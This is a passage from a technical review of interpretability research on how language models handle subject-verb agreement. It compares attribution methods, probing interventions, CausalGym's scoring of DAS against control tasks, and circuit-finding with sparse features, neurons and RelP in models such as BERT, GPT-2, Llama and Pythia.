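| BERT-base | – | 68.8% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 8.0% |
| BERT-large | – | 56.0% | 64.1% | 55.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 59.2% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 57.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
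| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |

No method is best on every model. Someone choosing a method by its results on GPT-2 would have picked ALTI-Logit, but on the larger Llama model it found the subject in only 61% of sentences, while AttnLRP found it in 89%. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain the difference, since the models are built from similar components. Gradient-times-input was close to random on GPT-2, although a version of it had ranked the subject first 56% to 81% of the time on Poerner and colleagues' recurrent networks. The sentences in the GPT-2 test were harder, but the drop is still a reason not to assume that a method that works on one kind of network will work on another.

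The BERT scores are not directly comparable with the others. BERT predicts a missing word from the whole sentence, about 30 tokens on average, while GPT-2 and Llama use only the 11 or so tokens before the verb. An attribution method applied to BERT therefore has more wrong words to pick from, and the words after the verb may also indicate whether it is singular or plural.

Arras and colleagues tried one measure that nearly every method failed. It required the subject to have a positive score and every other token a score of zero or below. Gradient-times-input did about as well as random scores, or slightly better, and the other methods did worse. They concluded that the measure was at fault. This seems right, because the subject should matter most, but nothing in grammar implies that other words, such as "to", should have no positive influence on the verb.

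### What if the model used a different word?

All these benchmarks share the weakness that a model may get the verb's number from a word other than the subject. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already signals a plural. If the model relied on "few", a method that correctly reported this would be marked wrong.

Poerner and colleagues give that example and accept that it makes the absolute scores unreliable, but they argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. This holds for large differences but is doubtful for small ones, because every accurate method loses points on such sentences, while a method that merely favours nouns does not. A lead of four or five percentage points could come from this alone.

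They had themselves rejected human judgement as the standard for explanations on similar grounds. One of their networks classified a post as being about electronics partly because it contained the surname Kolstad, which appeared mostly in electronics posts, but a human annotator had not marked the name as relevant. The subject of a sentence is a better label than an annotator's opinion, but it too describes what the model should use, which may differ from what it does use.

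One reply is to keep only the sentences where the model chose the right verb, as Arras and colleagues did. This removes the cases where an attractor clearly led the model to the wrong verb, but those are few, since the six models were right 92% to 97% of the time. A model can also be right by luck, since there are only two options and the plural was correct in 67% of the sentences. Ding and Koehn give an example where a transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The subject is "fact", but all three of their methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject, which can only be "recovery". The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on "recovery" and chosen the right verb because that noun is also singular.

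Attractors help more, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong. But the model could still use "few", "many" or "these", or an earlier noun that happens to have the same number as the subject. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of BLiMP sentences because a word like "many" or "most" came before the subject so often. The filtering steps that Arras and colleagues describe do not remove such sentences.

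A more direct approach is to change the input and measure how much the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares methods this way on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, masking the words each method ranks highest. This needs no label, so it also works where nobody knows which word should matter, as in the failures on realistic benchmarks that *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) investigates with a form of LRP. But sentences with missing words are unlike the model's normal input, so the output may change because the sentence is malformed rather than because information was lost.

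For agreement, the tester can avoid most of that damage by changing only "keys" to "key". If the model switches from "are" to "is", its choice depended on the subject in that sentence, whatever grammar prescribes. If it doesn't switch, the sentence is a bad test and can be dropped. This is the best of the replies, but Arras and colleagues did not apply it. The change can still produce ungrammatical phrases such as "many key", and a switch shows only that the subject made a difference, not that it mattered more than every other word.

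Kersten and colleagues' simplest sentences come close to such a check. The English SHA-RNN chose the right verb for 94.0% of sentences like "The boy greets" and 99.3% of those like "The boys greet". If each singular sentence has a plural counterpart, the network chose the right verb for both sentences in at least 93% of the pairs. The only other word, "the", is the same in both, so the network could only have got the verb's number from the noun. Yet in 88% of the plural sentences, "boys" did not get a higher attribution score for "greet" than for "greets".

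The objection about other words can't explain this result, but the method isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's score is +3 before it takes the noun into account, where positive scores favour the plural. "Boy" then contributes −5 and "boys" −1, giving totals of −2 and +2, so the network gets both verbs right even though "boys" pushes slightly towards the singular. Kersten and colleagues note that the network behaves as if it had a default, but leave the cause open. If a default explains the result, Contextual Decomposition correctly measured the effect of "boys" compared with no noun. But most people who ask why the model chose "greet" want to know the effect of "boys" compared with "boy", and they would draw the wrong conclusion from the score.

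The tester has to choose the comparison in any method that uses a blank input. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their benchmark partly because there is usually no way to tell which starting point is right. Using a minimal pair to set the starting point would make the test too easy to pass. If the tester starts from "The key to the cabinet" and moves to "The keys to the cabinet", every word except the subject is the same at both ends and scores exactly zero. The subject then gets all the credit, so integrated gradients would pass even on a model that had ignored it almost completely.

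## Can a method find the model's record of grammatical number and change it?

An attribution method assigns importance only to the words of the sentence. A probe can read the subject's number from the model's activations, but its success doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose the verb. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats what a probe can decode as an upper bound on the information the model could be using.

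An intervention can test whether the model uses a direction in its activations as its record of the subject's number, and grammar determines the right result in advance. If the model does, switching that direction from singular to plural should change the predicted verb from "is" to "are" and leave unrelated predictions unchanged.

### From reading number to switching it

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to read number from the internal states of an LSTM and to find where that information became corrupted in sentences the network got wrong. They then used the classifiers to adjust the states as the LSTM read difficult sentences, which considerably raised its agreement accuracy. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number information from BERT at different layers. They concluded that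 BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, one that corresponds to fixed directions in the activations, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs.

Erasing number should leave a model guessing. It is harder to make the model reliably wrong, which is what Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, set out to do with BERT. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the subject and took its weights as a first direction. They removed that direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had up to eight directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. If $\lambda_j$ is how far an activation $h$ extends along $b_j$, their intervention is

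$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases everything along these directions, and setting it to 2 reverses the sign of each value. The test sentences were like "The author that the teachers admire is happy", but with the main verb ("is") left out.

The largest effect came with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$. When Hao and Linzen changed every position at layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. If the change had only erased the subject's number, BERT would have been wrong about half the time. However, $\alpha = 5$ reverses the sign of each value and makes it four times as large, which is probably further than ordinary sentences ever put it. Smaller settings of $\alpha$ produced the same pattern more weakly. When applied to words other than nouns and verbs, the intervention did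 not make BERT worse at predicting them, whereas the same change along eight random directions multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average.

The record of number was not always at the subject's position. Making the change only there at layer 8 lowered accuracy to 57.5%, far less than making it at all positions did. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In sentences like this, a change at the subject did not affect accuracy, even when combined with a change at "admires". When the subject was the only word that showed its number, a change at that position in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero.

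In the top three layers, the intervention had no effect at any position until Hao and Linzen trained the probes at the main verb instead of the subject. Accuracy at layer 12 then fell to 7.6%. The earlier failure could have been mistaken for evidence that these layers contain no linear record of number. Hao and Linzen therefore say that their method can show that BERT uses such a record but can never rule out that it does.

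### How CausalGym scores a method

These studies used different models, sentences and measures, so we can't compare their results to learn which method is best at finding the direction a model uses. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built a common test, *CausalGym*, from SyntaxGym, a collection of psycholinguistic test suites. Three of CausalGym's 29 tasks cover subject–verb agreement, and the rest cover topics such as pronouns, negative polarity items, filler–gap sentences, and sentences that readers tend to misread at first.

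Each example uses a pair of sentence beginnings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (is) and "The authors near the senators" (are). Both continuations are grammatical, and the attractor, "senators", is the same in both. SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per suite, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates and recombined their parts. For each task they sampled 200 pairs for training and 50 others for testing. Using each pair in both directions, singular to plural and plural to singular, gave 400 training and 100 test examples.

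The model first runs on one sentence of the pair, the base $b$, and on the other, the source $s$. Let $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ be the residual stream at the same layer and the same place in the two sentences. A method proposes a direction $a$, a list of numbers of length one, and the intervention replaces $f(b)$ with

$$f^*(b, s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

The product $f(b)\cdot a$ measures how far the base activation extends along $a$. If this value is 3 for the base activation and −2 for the source activation, the intervention moves the base activation by −5 along $a$ and leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to $a$. The model then finishes its run on the base sentence with this one altered activation.

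The score is a log odds-ratio. With $y_b$ for the base sentence's correct next word, $y_s$ for the source's, and $p^*$ for the probabilities after the intervention, it is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives "is" ten times the probability of "are" before the intervention, and "are" five times the probability of "is" after it. The score is then $\ln(10 \times 5) = \ln 50$, or about 3.9. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0. The score measures how far the odds moved, not whether the verb switched. An intervention that moved the odds from 100 to 1 in favour of "is" to 2 to 1 in favour of "is" would also score 3.9.

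Arora and colleagues did this at every layer and at the end of every phrase in the template. They took the result from the best position in each layer and averaged these results over layers. The reasoning is that information from the subject has to pass through the residual stream somewhere in every layer to reach the verb, so a good method should find it in each one.

They compared seven ways of choosing $a$. The most elaborate is distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

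$$-\sum \log p^*(y_s \mid b, s)$$

over the training pairs. In other words, it looks for whatever direction makes the altered model most likely to produce the source sentence's word. The other methods never look at the model's output. The table gives the average results for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the comparison, with one extra row for copying the entire activation from the source sentence, which involves no direction at all. (The selectivity column is explained below.)

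| Method | How it chooses the direction | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains it to produce the source sentence's word | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two types of sentence | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one type's average activation from the other's | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | Sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and joins their centres | 1.87 | 1.54 |
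| PCA | Takes the direction in which the activations vary most | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | Adjusts the difference in means for the spread within each type | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | Draws it at random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole activation | Copies everything | 4.20 | 4.36 |

DAS has by far the highest score, and it led the other six methods at all nine model sizes. It also scores more than twice as high as copying the whole activation, which is odd because the whole activation includes whatever DAS found, along with everything else the model computed at that place.

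### The control task reverses the ranking

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech has found them in the activations or has learned the task from its training examples. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

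"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of real part-of-speech labels correctly and 71.2% of random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on real labels (97.3%) but also predicted 92.8% of random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The control also changed which layer of ELMo seemed to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

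Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions. In the control version of a task, the method has to make the model produce "dog" in place of one answer and "give" in place of the other, such as "he" and "she" in a pronoun task. The model has learned no such rule, so a method that only finds what the model uses should fail. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. They calculate it at each place and then take the best value.

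On Pythia-6.9B, DAS's score falls from 9.95 to 2.48, below the probe's 3.79. The probe leads in every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS still leads in the three smaller models, though only by 2.87 to 2.86 on Pythia-70m. Most of DAS's apparent advantage came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to produce.

The results vary widely across the 29 tasks in the average. On agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The author near the senators"), the methods scored similarly on Pythia-6.9B, with 4.93 for DAS, 4.16 for the probe and 4.56 for copying the whole activation. With an object relative clause ("The guard that the customers hated"), the probe beat DAS by 6.16 to 5.82. On other tasks, DAS far outscored copying the whole activation. On one type of sentence that readers tend to misread, DAS scored 17.55 and the whole activation 2.55. On another task, where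 the sentence contains four layers of embedded clauses, Pythia-6.9B was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Copying the whole activation scored only 0.32 there, as expected if the model has hardly learned the behaviour, but DAS scored 4.44. Someone who tested DAS only on subject–verb agreement could easily have missed the problem.

### Why DAS can succeed with any labels

The sentences in CausalGym's control task still differ in number, and the activations still record that difference, but the model has no link from number to "dog" or "give". DAS can create one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how with a two-dimensional example that carries over easily to this case.

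Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The second makes "give" more likely relative to "dog", and it is 0 in both the singular and the plural sentence. Copying the whole activation from the plural sentence changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which doesn't affect the odds of "give" against "dog". Let $a$ point halfway between the two axes, so that $a = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two activations differ by 0.71 along $a$, so the intervention adds $0.71a$, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. This makes "give" more likely by raising the second number to 0.5, even though that number is 0 in both sentences. The difference in means would give $a = (1, 0)$, and the intervention would then have no effect on "give".

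A real activation has thousands of numbers, which leaves a great deal of room for such mixtures. Let $\Delta = f(s) - f(b)$ be the change between the sentences and $w$ the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation. For small changes, the effect of intervening along $a$ is approximately

$$e(a) = (w \cdot a)(a \cdot \Delta)$$

If we divide the activation into directions at right angles to one another, their effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative effect in total. The largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair is

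$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

and DAS moves towards this maximum because its training keeps rewarding a larger effect. How far the maximum lies above the whole depends on the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured that angle at the last activation before the output and found a median of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle the best single direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

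They confirmed that the training goal is responsible by changing only that goal. They tested DAS on 90 tasks and fourteen models, again applying it to the last activation before the output. With standard training, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they trained DAS from the same random starting directions to match the whole activation's effect instead of exceeding it, the median result was within 3.0% of the target.

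If this kind of explanation is right, DAS should find effects even in a model that has learned nothing. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a variant of DAS on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, which had to answer "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise. They then ran the same method on a model of the same design with random weights. The intervention produced the predicted answer up to 69% of the time, only slightly better than the 66% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. At many places, the direction made both "yes" and "no" more likely without distinguishing between them. It is more telling that they also found directions that pushed the random model towards "dog" and "give". In CausalGym, DAS also found an effect in Pythia-1b before the model had been trained.

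Wu and colleagues could still tell the random model from the real one. The random model's directions fell to 0% when they changed the prompt or switched to another random model, whereas Alpaca's still worked well with different prices, irrelevant text, and "True" and "False" as the answers. New test cases can expose a direction that works by accident, but they don't remove the excess in a trained model. CausalGym already tests on pairs that DAS has not seen, and Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this catches only what is specific to the training sentences, so a shift that pushes every sentence the same way still passes.

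### How good a control is "dog" and "give"?

The control task gives good reason to doubt DAS, but its results need careful interpretation. In the table, the probe's selectivity is higher than its score. Since selectivity is the score minus the control score, the control score must sometimes be negative, which means that the intervention pushed the model towards the wrong arbitrary word. The difference is larger on agreement across a prepositional phrase, where the score is 4.16 and the selectivity is 5.83. Copying the whole activation on this task also gives a higher selectivity (6.28) than score (4.56).

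A likely reason is that "give" is a verb form that goes with plural subjects, so an intervention that changes the subject from singular to plural should make "give" more likely. If the control paired "give" with singular subjects, this real effect would produce a negative control score, and subtracting that score would count the effect in the method's favour a second time. Capping the selectivity for each task at the score for that task removes this bonus. The probe's average on Pythia-6.9B then falls from 3.79 to about 3.0, which is still higher than DAS's 2.5, so the reversal remains but the gap is less than half as large.

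The original control task has drawn a different objection. Barez and colleagues give the usual interpretation that random labels break any real relationship between the activations and the answer, so success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information. This seems right, since activations usually show which word the model has just read, and a label that always goes with the same word can be worked out from that. The paper tests a probe that uses a prompt to get the part of speech from the model. The probe was right about 74.48% of randomly assigned labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggest the opposite.

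A control is more useful the more closely it matches the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. Assigning each word a random label would not reveal this shortcut. The paper instead shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of its main probes do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

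### Copying everything as a yardstick

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing interventions with a simpler one, copying the whole activation at the same place. This involves no training, so it can't create a link that the model doesn't have, and CausalGym already reports its results. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the published DAS scores are typically two to three times those for whole activations. But DAS has higher selectivity than the whole activation only in the two smallest models.

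They also found an error in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the positions of the base and source tokens and affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected it and reran five model sizes, probes and the difference in means scored close to the whole activation on those tasks, so the published scores for these two methods are probably too low. DAS still scored higher than everything else on all 19, so the correction does not resolve the puzzle about DAS.

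Copying the whole activation could be misleading if it also copies something that works against number. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the noun can change along with its number, such as from "minister" to "senators", and the change of noun might partly cancel the effect of the plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with pairs in which only the number changed. DAS still had a larger effect than copying the whole activation in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing the noun but not its number had no effect on average.

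The comparison also matters for locating a model's record. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both effects at 18,221 places, each a particular layer and part of a sentence. DAS had the significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but DAS still changed the output, usually only slightly. Much of this worked through attention, because the direction that DAS learned made later positions attend to a place they would otherwise have ignored. When the researchers held the attention weights fixed, 58% of DAS's total excess effect disappeared, while copying the whole activation kept 90% of its effect.

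A map of DAS scores can therefore be partly right. Arora and colleagues used one to follow the information that lets Pythia-1b choose "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The information appeared to move from "No" to "that", then to "has", and then to "landed". The probe and DAS identified largely the same places as most important, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the path follows the places where copying the whole activation has its largest effect. But DAS still showed an effect at "No" in later layers, where copying the whole activation did almost nothing. Anyone reading the DAS map alone would think the model still relied on the first word in those layers.

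Tanyel and Ayvaz cite one group that regards such an effect as an illusion and another that sees it as evidence of dormant causal structure in the network. The distinction may not matter much for steering a model, but it matters a great deal for explaining why the model wrote "are", because a direction that can control the verb need not be the one that normally does. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation beside every learned effect, and not taking a learned effect as evidence that the model uses a place if copying the whole activation there does nothing. This check needs at most five extra runs per test pair.

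### What the benchmark can't settle

CausalGym is entirely in English, and all its models come from the Pythia family, trained on the same text in the same order. It also tests only one direction at a time, so it can't show whether a method has correctly found a record spread over several. One direction may be enough for a feature with two values, but Hao and Linzen got their strongest results in BERT with eight, and Lasri and colleagues found that nouns and verbs had separate encodings. The probe's score also depends on how it is trained. On Pythia-70m, it rose from 1.72 to 2.70 when Arora and colleagues changed how heavily they penalised large weights.

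Later papers use the same sentences to test whether an intervention changes only what it should. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) tests interventions on BERT with Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests a new method on both those sentences and CausalGym. In these papers, "selectivity" means that an intervention on number leaves other properties of the sentence unchanged, not that a probe does badly on arbitrary labels. Both papers measure selectivity with separate probes, which can show what the altered activations encode but leave open whether the model uses that information.

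The larger gap is that nobody knows which direction Pythia uses to store number, so CausalGym can check whether an intervention has the right outcome but not whether it uses the right direction. For example, in the experiments that introduced DAS, the method found a direction that behaved perfectly as a record of lexical entailment, the relation between "dog" and "animal", but that record could be broken down into representations of which words were present. Copying the whole activation doesn't help, because it shows how much information about number passes through a place, not which direction carries it. If a probe and DAS both switch the verb using different directions, CausalGym can show which had the larger effect, but not which one the model was using.

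## Do circuit-finding methods agree on how the model computes agreement?

Each intervention in CausalGym tests one direction at one place on the path from the subject to the verb. Researchers looking for a circuit want to find all the components that contribute to agreement and the connections between them. Because they don't know the correct mechanism, they can only check whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and whether different methods find the same circuit.

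This work began with LSTMs. Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, traced agreement to particular components of an LSTM, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done a year earlier. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured the importance of a model's parts by their indirect effects. If $m(x)$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other after sentence $x$, the indirect effect of a part is

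$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

where $a$ is the part's activation on $x$ and $a'$ is its activation on the other sentence of a minimal pair. In other words, the researcher gives one part the value it would have had if the subject's number were different, and records how far the verb preference moves.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model. Setting the other parts to zero is crude, because a part's value may never be zero in normal use. Mean ablation instead fixes each of these parts at its average value over many sentences. If a part's value is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, fixing it at the average removes its information about whether the current sentence's subject is singular or plural.

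Let $m(M)$ be the whole model's average preference for the right verb, $m(C)$ the preference when everything outside circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when everything is. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit itself ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

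Suppose the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated, 3 for the circuit alone and 1 for the rest of the model alone. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.75 and its completeness is 0.25. These scores needn't add up to 1. If a model has two separate groups of parts that can each produce the full preference, a circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness of 1, even though it leaves out half the mechanism. The omission shows up in its completeness, which is also 1 because the other group still works.

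### Features against neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an agreement benchmark that later studies have reused. They adapted sentences from Finlayson and colleagues to make four types of minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural.

| Type of sentence | Example beginning | Right / wrong verb |
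|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Marks and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better building blocks for circuits than neurons do. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, estimated the indirect effect of every feature with a form of integrated gradients, and kept the features with the largest effects. They then did the same with neurons. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's agreement behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They could destroy the behaviour by ablating a few features, but had to ablate hundreds of neurons to do the same. People also rated the features as easier to interpret.

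The feature circuits relied partly on information that the SAEs failed to capture, so these results are weaker evidence that SAEs are necessary than they first appear. An SAE never reproduces activations perfectly, and Marks and colleagues let the leftover error at each place count as a single part of the circuit, although it can contain a great deal of information. Without the errors in the residual stream, the circuits did much worse. The circuit they examined most closely, for agreement across a relative clause, was also far from complete. It had 86 parts, few enough for people to label, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

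A larger problem with the comparison was the meaning of "neuron". An MLP first computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the numbers it adds to the residual stream. In each layer of Pythia-1b, 8,192 neuron activations become 2,048 output numbers, each a mixture of contributions from many neurons. Marks and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used "neuron" for any single number in the model's internal lists, including these outputs.

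In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. A likely reason is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to learn distinct roles during training, while nothing comparable favours individual numbers in the output.

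With integrated gradients, the activation circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The gap disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to another attribution method, relevance patching (RelP). About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. The results were similar on two Gemma 2 models and when the method used only one sentence of each pair.

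The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry grammatical number from one word to another keep running and are not counted. A neuron that matters at two words is also counted twice. Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. The researchers read the texts that activate one neuron in layer 19 and concluded that it responds to plural subjects in English, but its automatic labels mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and "direct references to objects or concepts".

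### How RelP works

Exact indirect effects are expensive because each part needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates them all at once by multiplying the change in each part's activation by the gradient of $m$. This often fails in deep networks, where the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the same procedure but take the gradient through a simplified copy of the model:

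$$\mathrm{RelP}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial a}$$

Here $\tilde m$ is the verb preference computed by the copy. For each sentence, the copy freezes the nonlinear steps at the values they took in the real model:

- Attention heads keep their attention weights, so only the content they carry can vary.
- The steps that rescale the residual stream keep their scaling factor.
- Activation functions keep the factor by which they multiplied their input.

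The copy gives the same output as the real model on that sentence, but its gradients are steadier. Computing these gradients is equivalent to applying the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Attribution patching and RelP handle Llama's activation function differently. The function multiplies its input $z$ by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z = -1.28$ the gradient is about zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero, even though changing $z$ to 0 changes the output from $-0.28$ to 0. RelP freezes the gate at its current value of 0.22 and correctly estimates the change as $1.28 \times 0.22 = 0.28$. This estimate is exact only because the comparison value is 0. If $z$ changes to 1 instead, the output rises by 1.01, but RelP estimates 0.50.

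Llama's MLPs also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Scoring each quantity by its value times its gradient would count their product twice, so RelP halves the gradient at that multiplication.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with the exact effects on 100 pairs of sentences like "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention. RelP also takes little compute, since it needs one backward pass through the model, while Arora and colleagues' version of integrated gradients needed ten. But on a benchmark of coarser circuits, made of whole attention heads and MLPs, Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average score as attribution patching.

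Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran RelP on Pythia-70m with the features and "neurons" that Marks and colleagues had used. They again needed about 100 features to explain most of the behaviour and about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. So using a better attribution method on the same units did little to close the gap. The conclusion that neurons make poor circuits seems to have depended mainly on which numbers counted as neurons.

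### How a circuit forms in Pythia

Yao and colleagues used RelP to track agreement circuits through the training of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m. They found each circuit using 400 minimal pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and tested it on 192 others.

They measured circuits differently from Marks and colleagues. Let $G^b$ be the average log odds of the first sentence's correct verb against the second's, when the model reads the first sentence, and $G^s$ the same log odds when it reads the second. The necessity of a set of parts is the share of $G^b$ that disappears when those parts are mean-ablated, and its sufficiency is how far the verb preference moves when they take their values from the other sentence:

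$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b} \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

A sufficiency of 100% means that changing those parts has as much effect as changing the subject itself. Faithfulness requires disabling the rest of the model, but neither of these measures does. This matters when the candidate is a single attention head, because it is hard to say what "the rest" should include.

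At step 512, the models still chose singular verbs even when the subject was plural. All of them had largely learned agreement by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training. The median accuracy of the ten Pythia-410m runs was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

The circuits kept changing after that. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the estimate fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end of training. It fell similarly in most of the Pythia-410m runs. At each checkpoint, the smaller set of neurons mostly overlapped with the one before, so the computation seems to have become concentrated in neurons that already took part.

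These measures also show the change in Pythia-1b's leading attention head during training. Each head's score here is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The head that led early, in layer 15, scored 49% at step 2,000 and 4% at the end of training, when the layer 13 head that replaced it scored 67%. Many of the important neurons stayed in use but passed their information through the new head. The leading head also changed in six of the ten Pythia-410m runs.

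One of these runs is an even clearer case of a mechanism changing while behaviour stays the same. During training, the model suddenly got worse at other tasks, but not at agreement. At the last checkpoint before this setback, 12 subject neurons were enough to reach the 50% mark. By the end of training it took about 30, and none of the original 12 was among them.

### The final circuit

Yao and colleagues then tried to find the smallest circuit that explains agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1b. They started with 21 neurons, most chosen with RelP and a few by hand with the help of DAS, and dropped the three that mattered least. The resulting circuit consisted of the remaining 18 neurons and the attention head in layer 13.

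Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. This resembles the psychologists' proposal that only plural nouns carry a number feature. The head moves the information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons act. Three of these promote the correct verb and five work against it. Ablating the five strengthens the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%, so a circuit that left them out could have a faithfulness above 1.

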